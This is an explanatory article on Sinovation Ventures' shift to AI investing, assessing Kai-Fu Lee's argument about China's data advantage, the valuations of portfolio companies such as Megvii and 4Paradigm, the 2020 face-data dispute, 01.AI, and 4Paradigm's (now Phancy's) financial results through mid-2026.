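# Sinovation Ventures' turn to artificial intelligence and the record of its AI investments

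## How Sinovation made AI its main investment, 2009 to 2018

Sinovation Ventures is a venture capital firm in Beijing. Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's business in China since 2005, left Google in September 2009 and a few days later announced the firm, then called Innovation Works. He co-founded it with Hua Wang, a colleague from Google China. At first the firm mostly backed consumer internet companies. Between about 2015 and 2018 it made artificial intelligence its main field, because Lee believed that AI had become a matter of applying known methods and that China, with its data and entrepreneurs, would do this better than the United States. The companies it backed include Megvii, a face-recognition company; Momenta, a self-driving company; and 4Paradigm, which sells AI software to businesses.

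### How a venture fund earns money

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, buys shares in young private companies, and tries to sell those shares years later for much more. The firm earns management fees and carried interest, the two sources of income that AVCJ, a trade journal for Asian private equity, named in a February 2016 report on Innovation Works. The management fee is a yearly percentage of the fund, often about 2%, due whether or not the investments do well. Carried interest is the firm's share of the profit, commonly a fifth.

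Start-ups raise money in rounds, beginning with a small seed round, followed by the first large round, called Series A, and then Series B, C and so on. Each round sets a price per share. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, even if the new investors bought only a small part of the company. A private company valued at US$1 billion or more is called a unicorn. An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, which gives early investors a market in which to sell theirs.

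### From incubator to AI investor

Innovation Works was at first as much an incubator as a fund. Its staff looked for promising people, helped them start companies, and put the fund's money into the ones that seemed to be working. The funds grew from US$180 million in 2011 to US$275 million in 2012, and as they grew, the firm became more of an ordinary early-stage investor, according to AVCJ. Its best-known holdings in 2016 had little to do with AI. China Daily (2016) highlighted Wandoujia, an app store, and Meitu, a maker of selfie apps.

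Sinovation Ventures (2021) dated the start of its AI investing to 2012, in a Chinese-language post celebrating two of its companies' places on a list of promising AI start-ups. The firm chose that date in hindsight, when it wanted to be known for AI, and the post gives no example from 2012. The firm had certainly made some AI investments by September 2016, when AVCJ found 4Paradigm and Uisee, a developer of self-driving technology, in its portfolio, along with Wonder Workshop, an American robotics company.

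The turning point came that September, when the firm took its present name, which Lee said meant China leading innovation. It also closed two funds worth about US$675 million together, one of US$300 million and one of 2.5 billion yuan (US$374 million). The yuan fund was five times the size of the one before it, and many of its investors had never put money into a venture fund. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles Apple's phones, was the dollar fund's anchor investor, a large early backer whose commitment helps attract others. The two funds brought the total under the firm's management to more than US$1.2 billion.

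AI was still only one of several targets, alongside business software and entertainment content, according to China Economic Review's *Sinovation ventures raises $675mn in cooling environment*. Two months later, Lee told a forum in Beijing that AI was now the firm's most important category and that US$100 million had gone into 25 AI-related start-ups, according to the South China Morning Post's *Veteran tech investor Lee Kai-fu bets on AI as next internet wave* (2016). Nearly half of the firm's recent investments were in AI.

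The US$100 million, an average of US$4 million per start-up, was about 8% of the firm's US$1.2 billion. The 25 companies were also about 8% of a portfolio that had by then passed 300. So in late 2016 AI dominated the new deals but made up a small part of everything the firm had bought since 2009. "AI-related" is also a loose term. AVCJ later remarked that much of the growth in Chinese AI investment came from general technology companies relabelling themselves.

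### The AI Institute

In September 2016 the firm also opened the Sinovation Ventures AI Institute, with Lee as its chairman. Venture firms seldom employ their own researchers. Sinovation Ventures describes the Institute as a bridge between scientific discovery and application, and gives it five jobs: building reusable AI technology, training young engineers, starting companies, doing research with commercial prospects, and advising large businesses on how to use AI.

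Sinovation Ventures' *半年度报告* (2019), the half-year report of a separately listed affiliate that held the incubation business, gives the fullest account of what this meant in practice. In Beijing, the Institute's medical laboratory was working with hospitals on software to help diagnose diseases of the central nervous system, and its robotics laboratory was developing mechanical arms and mobile robots with manufacturers. A laboratory in Nanjing worked on computer-driven trading and tools for asset managers. In May 2019 the Institute added a language-processing research team in Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

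Sinovation trained students through DeeCamp, a summer camp that began in 2017. About 10,000 students applied in 2019 and nearly 600 got in. That year's camp ran for four weeks in four cities. Students took courses from well-known researchers, including Andrew Ng and Zhou Zhihua, and worked on 50 practical problems set by Huawei, the ride-hailing company Didi and about twenty other organisations. The camp also advertised the firm to people who might later start AI companies or work for them, though the half-year report doesn't include the number who did.

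The research did not directly pay for itself. One of the affiliate's subsidiaries, a research company named after both Sinovation and Megvii, lost 12.9 million yuan (under US$2 million) in the first half of 2019 on revenue of about 39,000 yuan. Any return from the Institute had to come through the companies it started. Sinovation credits it with seven. AInnovation, which sells AI systems to manufacturers and other businesses, started in March 2018 and later listed in Hong Kong. The others include Langboat, a language-processing company, and 01.AI, which Lee set up much later to build large language models.

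### The 2018 funds and Lee's warning

In April 2018 Lee raised US$500 million for the firm's fourth dollar fund, Fund IV, and earmarked about half of it for machine learning and similar fields. The firm's total under management rose to US$1.7 billion. Sinovation Ventures' *Former Google China head targets AI opportunities with new $900M Sinovation fund* gave the target for the whole fund as US$900 million, with the rest to come in yuan. In May the firm set up a US$391 million AI fund in Guangzhou. This may have been the 2.5 billion yuan, then US$397 million, that Lee had said in April he still wanted, or it may have been additional, since a separate yuan fund closed at US$361 million in June 2019. Either way, the firm had set aside far more for AI than the US$100 million of late 2016.

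Lee was raising this money while saying that AI start-ups cost too much. *China Fund Raises $500 Million to Snap Up Cheaper AI Startups*, a Bloomberg story that Sinovation Ventures reposted on its site, reports his prediction that some AI companies would "deliver nothing and go out of business". He expected investors to lose some of their enthusiasm as a result, and hoped prices would become more rational towards the end of the year. He planned to have the cash ready when prices fell.

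He was roughly right about the amount invested, but less clearly right about valuations. AVCJ calculated that investment in Chinese AI companies had grown by 3,500% in three years to about US$5 billion in 2018, which implies a starting point of about US$140 million. Partway through 2019, the year's total was US$1.1 billion, and the journal expected growth to level off. But the leading companies' valuations were still rising. Horizon Robotics, a chip designer that Sinovation had backed, raised US$600 million at a valuation of US$3 billion.

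Sinovation's American business ended soon afterwards. The firm had opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2013 and closed it in 2019, saying that the trade war between the US and China made it hard to get into American deals. The financial loss was probably small, because the terms of the 2016 dollar fund had capped investment in American companies at 10% of the fund, or US$30 million. The conflict had a greater effect on the firm's Chinese holdings through the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations that may receive American technology only if the exporter has a licence. Megvii and 4Paradigm were both added to it.

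### Five unicorns worth US$21 billion

A slide deck for one of Lee's lectures, which New York University's engineering school keeps online, has a page on Sinovation's "AI unicorns" with a total valuation of US$21 billion. The deck is undated, but its figures are mostly for 2017 and one slide describes the situation in 2018. *The Era of AI* gives each of the five companies a valuation and a multiple, meaning the current estimated value of Sinovation's investment divided by its cost.

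The slide's text describes the five companies without naming them. Four can be matched with some confidence. 4Paradigm was in the portfolio by 2016, and the firm counted Momenta and Horizon Robotics among its AI unicorns in a 2021 post. The technology reporter Sarah Dai listed 4Paradigm, Momenta and Megvii (under its product name, Face++) among China's AI unicorns, and Megvii is linked to Sinovation through the joint research company. The fifth, a maker of mining machines and AI chips, fits Bitmain. MacroPolo described Bitmain as the largest manufacturer of chips for mining cryptocurrency, the computing work that earns new bitcoins, and said it released its first AI chip in October 2017. Horizon fits its description least well of the five, since Lee wrote of "consumer" AI chips.

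| Lee's description, shortened | Probable company | Valuation | Multiple | Highest implied valuation at purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining machines and AI chips | Bitmain | US$15 billion | 13 | US$1.15 billion |
| AI in finance | 4Paradigm | US$1 billion | 12 | US$83 million |
| Computer vision | Megvii | US$2.2 billion | 72 | US$31 million |
| Self-driving | Momenta | US$1 billion | 22 | US$45 million |
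| Consumer AI chips | Horizon Robotics | US$1.5 billion | 8 | US$188 million |

The pairing of figures with companies rests on the order of the text, where each valuation comes just before a description. The opposite reading can be ruled out fairly safely: it would leave the consumer-chip company with no valuation at all and the US$15 billion with no company except a second mention of computer vision. The five figures add up to US$20.7 billion, which Lee rounded to 21. (On a later slide the total is 23, with no explanation.)

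Bitmain accounted for about 72% of the AI unicorns' combined valuation, and the others came to US$5.7 billion. In 2018 Bitmain's business was bitcoin, though its founder estimated that AI chips would bring in 40% of revenue within five years, according to MacroPolo.

The last column of the table is calculated from Lee's figures. If Sinovation's investment in Bitmain has grown 13-fold and Bitmain is now worth US$15 billion, the whole company was worth at most about US$1.15 billion on average when Sinovation bought its shares, and less if it has issued new shares since. Bitmain may therefore have been worth close to US$1 billion already. The other four companies were cheap, especially Megvii, and are the kind an early-stage investor is supposed to find.

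The US$21 billion is also the total value of the companies. Most of it belonged to founders, employees and other investors, and Lee's slide does not show the size of Sinovation's stakes.

### Paper value and cash

The Megvii entry was the most impressive of the five. The slide doesn't give the sum invested, but if Sinovation had paid US$1 million for its shares, a multiple of 72 would have valued them at US$72 million, though the firm might not yet have received any cash. The valuation came from the price a later investor had paid for a different and probably much smaller batch of shares, and such shares often carry a right to be repaid first if the company does badly. Sinovation needed an IPO or a buyer to turn its own shares into cash. If the price had halved by then, they would have sold for US$36 million. With carried interest at a fifth of the US$35 million profit, the firm would have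 received US$7 million and the fund's investors US$29 million, before fees. That would still be a superb investment, though the investors would have received far less than the US$72 million valuation, and they would have received nothing if the shares were never sold.

Lee's multiples also came from the same market he was calling overpriced in April 2018, and the slide lists only the winners. By a rough calculation, if the firm had put equal sums into 25 AI start-ups, the number Lee gave in 2016, and all but these five had failed, the total would still have been worth about five times the money invested, on paper. If Megvii had failed too, it would have been worth about twice the money invested. The real sums were surely unequal, and the number of start-ups grew after 2016, so neither figure is an estimate of what the funds earned.

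A proper estimate would need the funds' own results, and no outside investor in them is known to have reported a return, though such a report may exist. The firm has published multiples only for single companies. Sinovation Ventures (2021) claimed a return of tens of times its investment in Zhihu, a question-and-answer site that went public that year, and hundreds of times its first cheque to the company. Zhihu was an internet investment made before the turn to AI, and one company's multiple is weak evidence of the return on a fund that holds dozens.

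The listed affiliate's accounts leave out the venture funds. In November 2015 the firm applied to list its fund management business together with the incubator, but China's securities regulator then stopped private equity firms from raising capital on that market, and only the incubator was listed. Its accounts do give a small example of paper value. In mid-2019 the affiliate carried its own equity investments at 213 million yuan, including about 75 million of unrealised gain. The whole amount was an estimate because the holdings had no market price. In the preceding six months its investing activities had brought in 35 million yuan in cash, of which 34 million came from a maturing bank deposit product. The shareholders voted in December 2019 to take the company off the exchange, according to Sinovation Ventures' delisting notice (2020).

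## The argument from China's data and speed of application

Lee explained the firm's bet in *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, and in talks and essays from the same period. He argued that researchers had already made the key discovery, deep learning, and had published it for anyone to use. The remaining work was to apply it to one industry after another, which took data more than star researchers. Lee thought China's companies would make much of the money in AI because China had the most data, as well as hardened entrepreneurs, ample capital and a helpful state. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since Sinovation was raising funds to invest in such companies.

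### From discovery to application

Deep learning trains a network of many layers of simple calculations on examples with known answers. If the examples are a million past loans, each marked repaid or unpaid, the network adjusts its internal numbers until it can predict which new borrowers will repay. In *The Four Waves of A.I*, Lee (2018) compared deep learning to electricity, which people spent years learning to use for lighting, cooking and trains. Lee argued that AI had likewise moved from discovery to implementation, and counted only one true breakthrough in the field's 60 years.

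Lee accepted that the best researchers were American. In a talk soon after the book appeared, he said that Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one among perhaps a thousand "super experts" (Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*). But he thought China had more of the 100,000 or so ordinary experts, and far more people with basic skills. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford, had found nearly the opposite for ordinary experts. His *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) put the number of AI experts at about 39,000 in China and 79,000 in the United States. Definitions of an expert vary widely, but Lee's numbers were guesses.

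In his lecture slides, Lee credits China with three times as many mobile internet users as the United States, ten times as many food deliveries, 50 times the mobile payments and 300 times the shared bicycle rides.

The argument from capital rested on one very good year. According to Ding, Chinese companies' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, when American companies received 38%. Lee knew of no central funding attached to the national AI plan of July 2017, but he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the plan had made banks more willing to buy AI software, and that the companies Sinovation had backed sold a lot more as a result.

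### The data loop and the four waves

Lee's slides list five conditions for a working AI product: a huge amount of data, accurate and objective labels, a single domain, computing power, and AI experts. A label is the answer the system learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. A single domain means one narrow task. For example, a system that approves loans can't also manage investments.

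A product that meets these conditions can improve through a loop. More data makes the product better, and a better product attracts more users, who produce more data and more revenue. The revenue pays for scientists and machines, which improve the product again. Of two equally good companies, the one with the larger home market should pull further ahead each year.

Lee divided the uses of AI into four waves, according to where the data come from.

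| Wave | Start, on Lee's slide | Source of data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | 1998 | Clicks and purchases | Recommending products |
| Business AI | 2004 | Records that companies already keep | Predicting loan defaults |
| Perception AI | 2011 | Cameras, microphones and other sensors | Recognising faces |
| Autonomous AI | 2015 | Sensors on machines that move | Driving cars |

Sinovation invested in 4Paradigm (business AI), Megvii (perception AI) and Momenta (autonomous AI). According to one slide, China would catch up with the United States in five years, or by about 2023.

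### How much more data is worth

Six months before the book came out, Ding had quantified the argument by estimating each country's share of the world total in chips, data, research and the commercial AI sector, then averaging the four shares. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, with 20% of the world's mobile users to America's 5.5%. Data would have to matter over four times as much as each of the other three factors for the two countries to draw level. Solving for equal totals with Ding's scores gives about 5.2 times. The index is crude because it uses the number of mobile users as a proxy for all data, but it gives an idea of how heavily the thesis depends on data.

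How much data matters depends on the task. Preston McAfee, an economist who had worked for Google and Microsoft, thought Lee was right about web search, because people keep looking for new songs and videos, and the company with the most queries spots them first. But in *Review of AI Superpowers*, he thought a shortage of data was less likely to hold back a system that classifies photographs. Data also loses value at very different speeds. A labelled photo of the Golden Gate Bridge is still useful after 50 years, while news data loses half its value in less than a day.

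One of Lee's own examples shows diminishing returns from data. In his talk to the Council on Foreign Relations, he guessed that a self-driving car might be 1% safer than a human driver at launch, 80% safer after five years of data gathering and 90% safer after ten. On those figures, the first five years of data would prevent 79 of every 100 accidents that human drivers would have had, and the next five years only 10 more.

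So the tenfold advantage in data that Lee claimed for Chinese companies may be worth much less than it sounds. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of the data cuts a system's errors by a tenth. Ten times the data is a little over three doublings, which would leave about 70% of the errors. A rival with less data could match that by using an algorithm that made 30% fewer errors. But Lee was comparing companies with equal skill and funding, and a 30% difference between them could well decide which one wins the market.

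### Who holds the data

Lee's slides present bicycle rides, meals and payments together as evidence of one national advantage, but under his own condition that the data come from a single domain, most of this data is useless for most products. Payment records, for example, can't train a system to recognize faces or drive a car. Lee conceded as much to the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that the data belongs to the application that collects it. He then made the narrower claim that a typical Chinese application has three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and three to four times as much detail about each, and so about ten times as much data.

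The claim about user numbers is weak for the largest companies. Matt Sheehan pointed out in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) that WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, had 1.1 billion users, while Facebook had 2.3 billion because its users came from all over the world. Sheehan agreed with Lee that Chinese data was more detailed, since Chinese apps recorded far more of what people did offline. But American data was more accurate, better organised and more varied. Variety matters because a system trained on a billion Chinese faces might struggle to recognise faces in Ethiopia or Norway.

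Sheehan did find that China had one advantage in face recognition, access to data from public cameras. Leading Chinese face-recognition start-ups were collecting hundreds of millions of face scans through work with the police, some of it to track the Uighur minority. This advantage has little to do with the consumer habits that Lee emphasised.

The loop is also a strange argument for a venture firm to make, because it works best for companies that already have users. In 2018 Lee said the loop made it "harder and harder for newcomers to build a strong position", according to BCG's *How AI Will Reshape Companies, Industries, and Nations*. In the Council on Foreign Relations talk, Lee answered that Chinese companies constantly invade one another's markets. His example was WeChat, which had won about 40% of the payments market from Alipay. But WeChat belonged to Tencent, one of the largest internet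 companies in the world, so it is poor evidence that a start-up could do the same.

How quickly China applies AI is also open to doubt. Phone payments spread quickly among consumers, but hospitals and factories need orderly digital records before they can use AI, and MacroPolo judged American organisations to be far ahead in keeping them. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argued that China is weak at spreading new technology throughout its economy, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technology and regulatory obstacles. If Ding is right, Lee was wrong about application, the stage at which he thought China was strongest.

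### Smart Finance and the 1,200 weak features

Smart Finance, a lending company Lee used as an example in the book, fits the loop better than most. China Daily (2017) and Quartz both reported that Sinovation had invested in it, but neither gives the size of the stake. Its app, Yongqianbao, offered loans of 500 to 5,000 yuan (roughly US$70 to US$700) for seven to 30 days, according to AI Ecosystem's database entry *Yongqianbao Company*.

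A borrower typed in a few details and let the app collect data from the phone. The software estimated the chance of repayment from the records of earlier borrowers, and approved or refused the loan in about two seconds. The company said it had found over 1,200 "weak features", facts with a small but stable correlation with repayment. Lee's favourite example was the phone's battery level.

Many weak features can be informative together, even if each is almost useless alone. Suppose 3% of borrowers default, and each feature raises or lowers the odds of default by 1%. A borrower with 700 unfavourable features and 500 favourable ones would have about seven times the average odds, or a default risk of about 18%. This calculation assumes the features are independent, which they surely weren't, so the real gain would have been smaller.

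Small, short loans suit this method unusually well. Each loan ended as repaid or unpaid within about a month, which gave the company an objective label that a mortgage lender may wait years to get. Lee also expected a large number of loans, 30 million in one year, according to Quartz.

He also said that the default rate was much lower than the banks'. That comparison means little without the interest rates and types of borrower, especially as Quartz described the product as payday loans. A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Quartz expected the technology to carry over easily to other loans. The software might, but repayment of a two-week loan is weak evidence of how someone would repay a 20-year mortgage.

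Smart Finance is a good illustration of how the loop was supposed to work, but it is unclear what became of it, so it is not evidence that the loop produced a lasting business.

### The 2020 dispute over face data

Megvii needed pictures of faces to build its product, rather than data like Smart Finance's, and large consumer companies held many of them. On 12 September 2020 Lee told a technology forum in Beijing that Sinovation had introduced Megvii to early partners, including Ant Group, which runs Alipay, and Meitu, the selfie-app company in Sinovation's own portfolio. Megvii then collected facial data from these partners, according to Mo and Han's account of the speech in *Kai-Fu Lee’s Remarks Set Off Firestorm Over Facial Recognition* (2020). Global Times' *Companies ‘must be open’ about personal data collection* (2020) was more direct, reporting that Lee said he had helped Megvii obtain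 the data.

Ant denied it the same day. "Ant Group has never provided any facial recognition data to Megvii," it said, in China Banking News's translation. Megvii had only licensed its algorithms to Ant, which ran them itself. Megvii's denial was more careful. It said that it had "not actively collected any personal data from end users".

Lee then offered a "deep apology" for a "verbal error". He wrote that he had helped Megvii find partners but that, as he understood it, "the data was always stored on the servers of cooperative clients". Sinovation told Mo and Han that he had oversimplified.

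It is unclear which version is right. Lee had been close to the events and his first account was quite specific, but he withdrew it at once and both companies contradicted it. Ant had a strong reason to want the matter closed, since it was preparing to list its shares at an expected value of US$200 billion.

Neither version supports the thesis much. If Megvii did receive the faces, it depended on other companies being willing to share them and on rules loose enough to allow it. Ding had already warned in 2018 that a new data protection law might end the advantage of lax privacy rules. If Megvii didn't receive them, China's huge stock of selfies stayed with the companies that had collected it and did little directly for Megvii, the start-up Sinovation owned shares in.

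### What large language models did to the thesis

The weakest point in Lee's argument was its premise that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming. He himself told the Council on Foreign Relations that this "may very well be wrong". If another breakthrough did come, the United States would probably lead it.

The breakthrough had already begun. In June 2017 researchers at Google had published the transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT in November 2022, within the five years Lee had given China to catch up. Chinese laboratories were following the American ones. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an Asterisk interview about Chinese language models from 2020 to 2022, Ding said he had not seen a Chinese paper describing a model trained with human feedback,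 the technique that made such models useful as assistants.

Lee defended part of his argument in a 2024 talk to The Economic Club of New York, saying that data was still the new oil because language models also improve with more of it. That is true, but developers now needed public text more than records of what Chinese consumers bought, and much of the best text was in English. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* counts the larger supply of publications and internet text as an American advantage, while granting that China excels at collecting video.

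Language models also removed two of Lee's five conditions, at least for the main stage of training. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word serves as the label, and a single model can handle many domains. A bank that once needed its own loan records to build anything useful could now start from a general model, though it would still need the records to predict defaults.

Stephen Roach, a Yale economist who had invited Lee to lecture to his class in 2019, also saw a political problem. Roach (2023) wrote that large language models benefit from a free flow of ideas, and that this left China's leaders with a dilemma.

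The other premise, that everyone could use the latest discoveries, also became less certain. OpenAI kept its best models closed, and Lee told the Economic Club that the company should rename itself "Closed AI". He feared that everyone else would become beholden to one or two companies.

### 01.AI gives up the model race

Lee responded by founding 01.AI in Beijing in 2023 to build models himself. By February 2024, the company had released all its work as open source. Computing power, where Ding had scored China lowest, was now a serious constraint. 01.AI stockpiled Nvidia chips before the US government restricted their export, and got more from Alibaba, one of its investors, according to Fortune (2024). Lee said then that the company was nearing profitability.

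Kai-Fu Lee changed course in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released powerful models that anyone could download. DigFin reported that 01.AI began to develop applications that run on DeepSeek's models. Lee said in July 2026 that building models from scratch now made sense only for a few companies with practically unlimited resources, according to Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026). 01.AI instead adapts other developers' open models and combines them with data software for large organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, reported that half of 01.AI's business was outside China.

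The company had orders of more than 1.5 billion yuan (a little over US$200 million) by May 2026 and planned an IPO in 2027, according to KrASIA's *01.AI targets 2027 IPO*. Orders are not yet revenue, and the company was still aiming for its first profit two years after Lee had called profitability near. Zhipu, a Beijing rival, had kept building models and still reached the stock market, raising about US$558 million in its Hong Kong IPO in January (CGTN, 2026).

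In a sense the change brought Lee back to what he recommended in 2018, because 01.AI now applies methods that others have published. But its customers supply the data, and many of them are abroad, so the size of China's population helps it little.

### China and the United States in late 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models with downloadable weights (the internal numbers that let anyone run and adapt a model) are Chinese and some months behind. In language models, China had not caught up by 2023 and still has not quite done so, but the gap is small.

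Chinese companies have been more successful at getting others to use their models than Lee's argument would suggest. Trivium China, a research firm, describes their cheap open models as increasingly attractive to Western companies. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, for its customer-service assistant. Lee had expected Chinese companies to apply American discoveries, but here an American company is applying models built by a Chinese one.

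## AI sold to companies: 4Paradigm and AInnovation

4Paradigm and AInnovation sell AI to other companies, the market Lee called business AI. 4Paradigm's early customers were banks, and AInnovation sells mostly to factories. Both are now listed in Hong Kong, so their accounts are public. 4Paradigm's revenue grew more than sevenfold between 2020 and 2025, but neither company has made much profit, mainly because each new sale has required a lot of labour, hardware or research.

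### Prediction software for banks

4Paradigm's founder, Dai Wenyuan, had spent four years working on the advertising system at Baidu, the Chinese search company. A central task in such a system is predicting which advert a person will click. Banks have similar problems, such as predicting which payments are fraudulent, but far fewer AI engineers. 4Paradigm set out to make up for this shortage with a software package called Sage.

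To detect fraud, a bank starts with its records of past payments, each marked fraudulent or genuine. Sage tries many ways of combining the details, such as the amount, the time and the customer's earlier spending, and keeps the model that does best on payments held back for testing. The bank then uses this model to score each new payment. This automated search is called AutoML, and it lets staff with little or no programming skill do much of the work. With different labels, the same procedure can find customers likely to buy a product, which was 4Paradigm's first job in finance, in 2015. From 2017 it also built risk-control models for one of China's largest state-owned banks, which bought about 20 million yuan (US$3 million) of its products in 2018, according to *Global Offering*, 4Paradigm's IPO prospectus.

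This suited Lee's argument well because the banks already had the records, the outcomes served as labels, each model did one narrow task, and the work required no scientific discovery. But 4Paradigm had little of the data loop that Lee described. Its software mostly ran on the customers' own servers, so each bank's records improved only that bank's models. 4Paradigm gained experience and reusable code from each customer, but no growing stock of data. China's size gave it many possible customers, a more ordinary advantage than a data loop.

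### What Sinovation bought

When 4Paradigm listed, Sinovation Ventures (2023) wrote that it had led the company's Series A in 2015 and invested in three further rounds. The prospectus contradicts this. HongShan, formerly Sequoia Capital's Chinese arm, supplied all US$4 million of the Series A in August 2015. Sinovation's third dollar fund first invested on 31 January 2016, putting US$2.1 million into a US$3.5 million round called Series A-1. Beijing Innovation, presumably Sinovation's yuan fund, invested 39.8 million yuan (about US$6 million) in July 2016, and the two funds together added about US$2.5 million in November 2017.

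Sinovation may count the A-1 round as part of the Series A. Even so, the delay was expensive, because 4Paradigm's valuation had risen from US$27 million to US$70 million in under six months.

The purchases cost about US$10.7 million in total and came to roughly 3.6% of the company at its IPO, if Sinovation made no other purchases or sales. Lee's lecture slide gave a multiple of 12 at a valuation of US$1 billion, which fits the January 2016 purchase alone. At the price of the October 2018 round, all the purchases together were worth about six times their cost.

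### The economics of custom projects

A software company usually hopes to write a program once and sell it many times. Suppose two companies each spend 100 million yuan a year on research and charge every customer 1 million yuan. The first sells a finished program that costs 100,000 yuan to install, so it needs 112 customers to cover its research. The second builds a new system for each customer at a cost of 650,000 yuan, so it needs 286. Once both have covered their research, another 100 customers would add 90 million yuan to the first company's profit but only 35 million to the second's.

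4Paradigm moved towards custom work as it grew.

| Share of 4Paradigm's revenue | 2020 | 2022 | First quarter of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licences | 17% | 19% | 16% |
| Servers with the software installed | 49% | 29% | 26% |
| Custom applications and other services | 34% | 52% | 58% |

4Paradigm's revenue rose from 942 million yuan in 2020 to 3.08 billion in 2022. Custom applications and other services, which the company priced mainly by the labour involved, accounted for 59% of the increase, and licences for about 20%.

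The gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells) was still 46% in 2020 and 48% in 2022, so custom work was not ruinous in itself. Research was the bigger problem. It cost 1.65 billion yuan in 2022, more than the gross profit of 1.49 billion, and had grown nearly as fast as revenue.

One likely reason is that 4Paradigm kept entering new industries. Between 2020 and 2022, finance fell from 31% of revenue to 17%, while energy rose to 20% and transport rose from nothing to 13%. A power company has little use for a fraud model, so each industry probably required much new work.

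4Paradigm's large customers tended to come back, and those that had bought before supplied 70% of its revenue from large customers in 2022. But the company sold few subscriptions and had to win each repeat order. It also made 68% of its sales through system integrators, firms that combine several suppliers' products into one system for the final customer. Banks in particular liked to buy this way, to avoid negotiating with many suppliers.

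4Paradigm lost 750 million yuan in 2020, 1.80 billion in 2021 and 1.65 billion in 2022. The business used less cash than these figures suggest. About 1.1 billion yuan of the 2022 loss came from share awards to staff and from interest on the company's obligation to buy back investors' shares in some circumstances. Without those charges and the cost of preparing the IPO, the loss was about 500 million.

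### The Entity List and the IPO

On 2 March 2023 the US government added 4Paradigm to the Entity List. The company could keep using American technology it already had, but American officials would normally refuse a licence for anything more, including updates. The entry gave one address in Beijing, and 4Paradigm decided to treat all eight of its companies there as covered. Its other subsidiaries could still buy American technology for themselves, but not for those eight.

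The restrictions had little visible effect on sales. Revenue grew by 36% in 2023, down from 53% the year before, but growth had already slowed to 34% in the first quarter, most of which came before the listing. The restrictions may even have helped sales later. In the company's *Annual Report 2025*, published under its new name, Phancy, management attributes part of its growth to customers replacing foreign technology with Chinese products. ModelHub, one of its newer products, adapts AI models to run on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese makers. Broader American controls on chip exports to China probably did more to create this demand than 4Paradigm's own listing.

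4Paradigm went public in Hong Kong on 28 September 2023, on its fourth attempt, according to *Fourth Paradigm Clinches HKD1.02bn IPO on Fourth Endeavour* (2023), a notice from O'Melveny, the underwriters' law firm. It sold 18.4 million shares, about 4% of the company, at HK$55.60 each, the bottom of the offer range. The sale raised HK$1.02 billion (US$130 million), or HK$836 million after costs. That price valued the company at HK$25.8 billion (US$3.3 billion), based on figures in Caixin's *AI Startup 4Paradigm Aims to Raise $113 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2023).

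That valuation was based on very little trading. Cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before an offering opens, bought 74% of the shares offered, according to the company's *Announcement of Offer Price and Allotment Result*. Other investors together bought fewer than five million.

The price also disappointed later investors. Those who bought in November 2020 had paid US$7.08 a share, and the IPO price was about US$7.10. Three of them got a promise from Dai shortly before the listing. If the company didn't also list in mainland China within three years, at a valuation of at least US$7.5 billion, they could sell him any shares they couldn't trade in Hong Kong, at cost plus interest.

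### Phancy and the market for computing capacity

4Paradigm changed its English name to Phancy in January 2026 and kept its stock code, 6682. Its losses have shrunk every year since 2021, and it made a profit in the first half of 2026.

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Gross margin | Profit or loss (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.02 | 47% | −1,802 |
| 2022 | 3.08 | 48% | −1,653 |
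| 2023 | 4.20 | 47% | −921 |
| 2024 | 5.26 | 43% | −296 |
| 2025 | 7.14 | 35% | −38 |
| First half of 2026 | 3.77 | 33% | +128 |

Phancy's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) confirms revenue of 3,765 million yuan, up 43.4% from a year earlier. Of the 128 million yuan of profit, 119 million belonged to Phancy's shareholders and the rest to minority owners of its subsidiaries.

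The profit, however, came from 450 million yuan of "other gains", mainly increases in the value of Phancy's investments in other companies, rather than from selling AI. Without those gains, the operating profit of 136 million yuan would have been a loss of about 313 million. On the same basis, the loss a year earlier was about 123 million, so the underlying business got worse even though the reported result improved. Part of the decline came from a charge of 234 million yuan for customers who might not pay. Phancy normally gives customers up to 90 days to pay, but about half of the 3.1 billion yuan they owed in June 2026 was more than three months old.

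Phancy divides its business into three segments. The AI Platform segment brought in 3,088 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or 82% of revenue. It includes Sage, cloud services, ModelHub and software that lets several tasks share one AI chip. Many of the segment's customers run AI on their own premises to keep control of their data. The API segment sells access to AI models and charges by the token, a word or piece of a word. Its revenue rose almost tenfold in a year, from 48 million yuan to 464 million. The Agentic AI segment builds systems for tasks such as electricity trading and takes a share of the customer's gains. Its revenue rose 5% to 214 million yuan.

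The platform segment mixes old and new products, so its figures understate how much the business has changed. The costs show this more clearly. In the first half of 2026, Phancy spent 2.13 billion yuan on finished goods, mostly hardware from other suppliers. These goods would have made up 57% of its revenue even if it had resold them all at cost. Pay and share awards for its 541 employees came to less than 4% of revenue, so most of its 1.2 billion yuan of research spending must have gone to outside suppliers.

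Phancy now also buys a lot of computing equipment for its own use. Capital spending reached 2.24 billion yuan in six months, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Phancy 2026 Interim Results* (2026), a reposted press release. Borrowings rose from about 200 million yuan to 1.66 billion over the same period, and cash and deposits fell by half.

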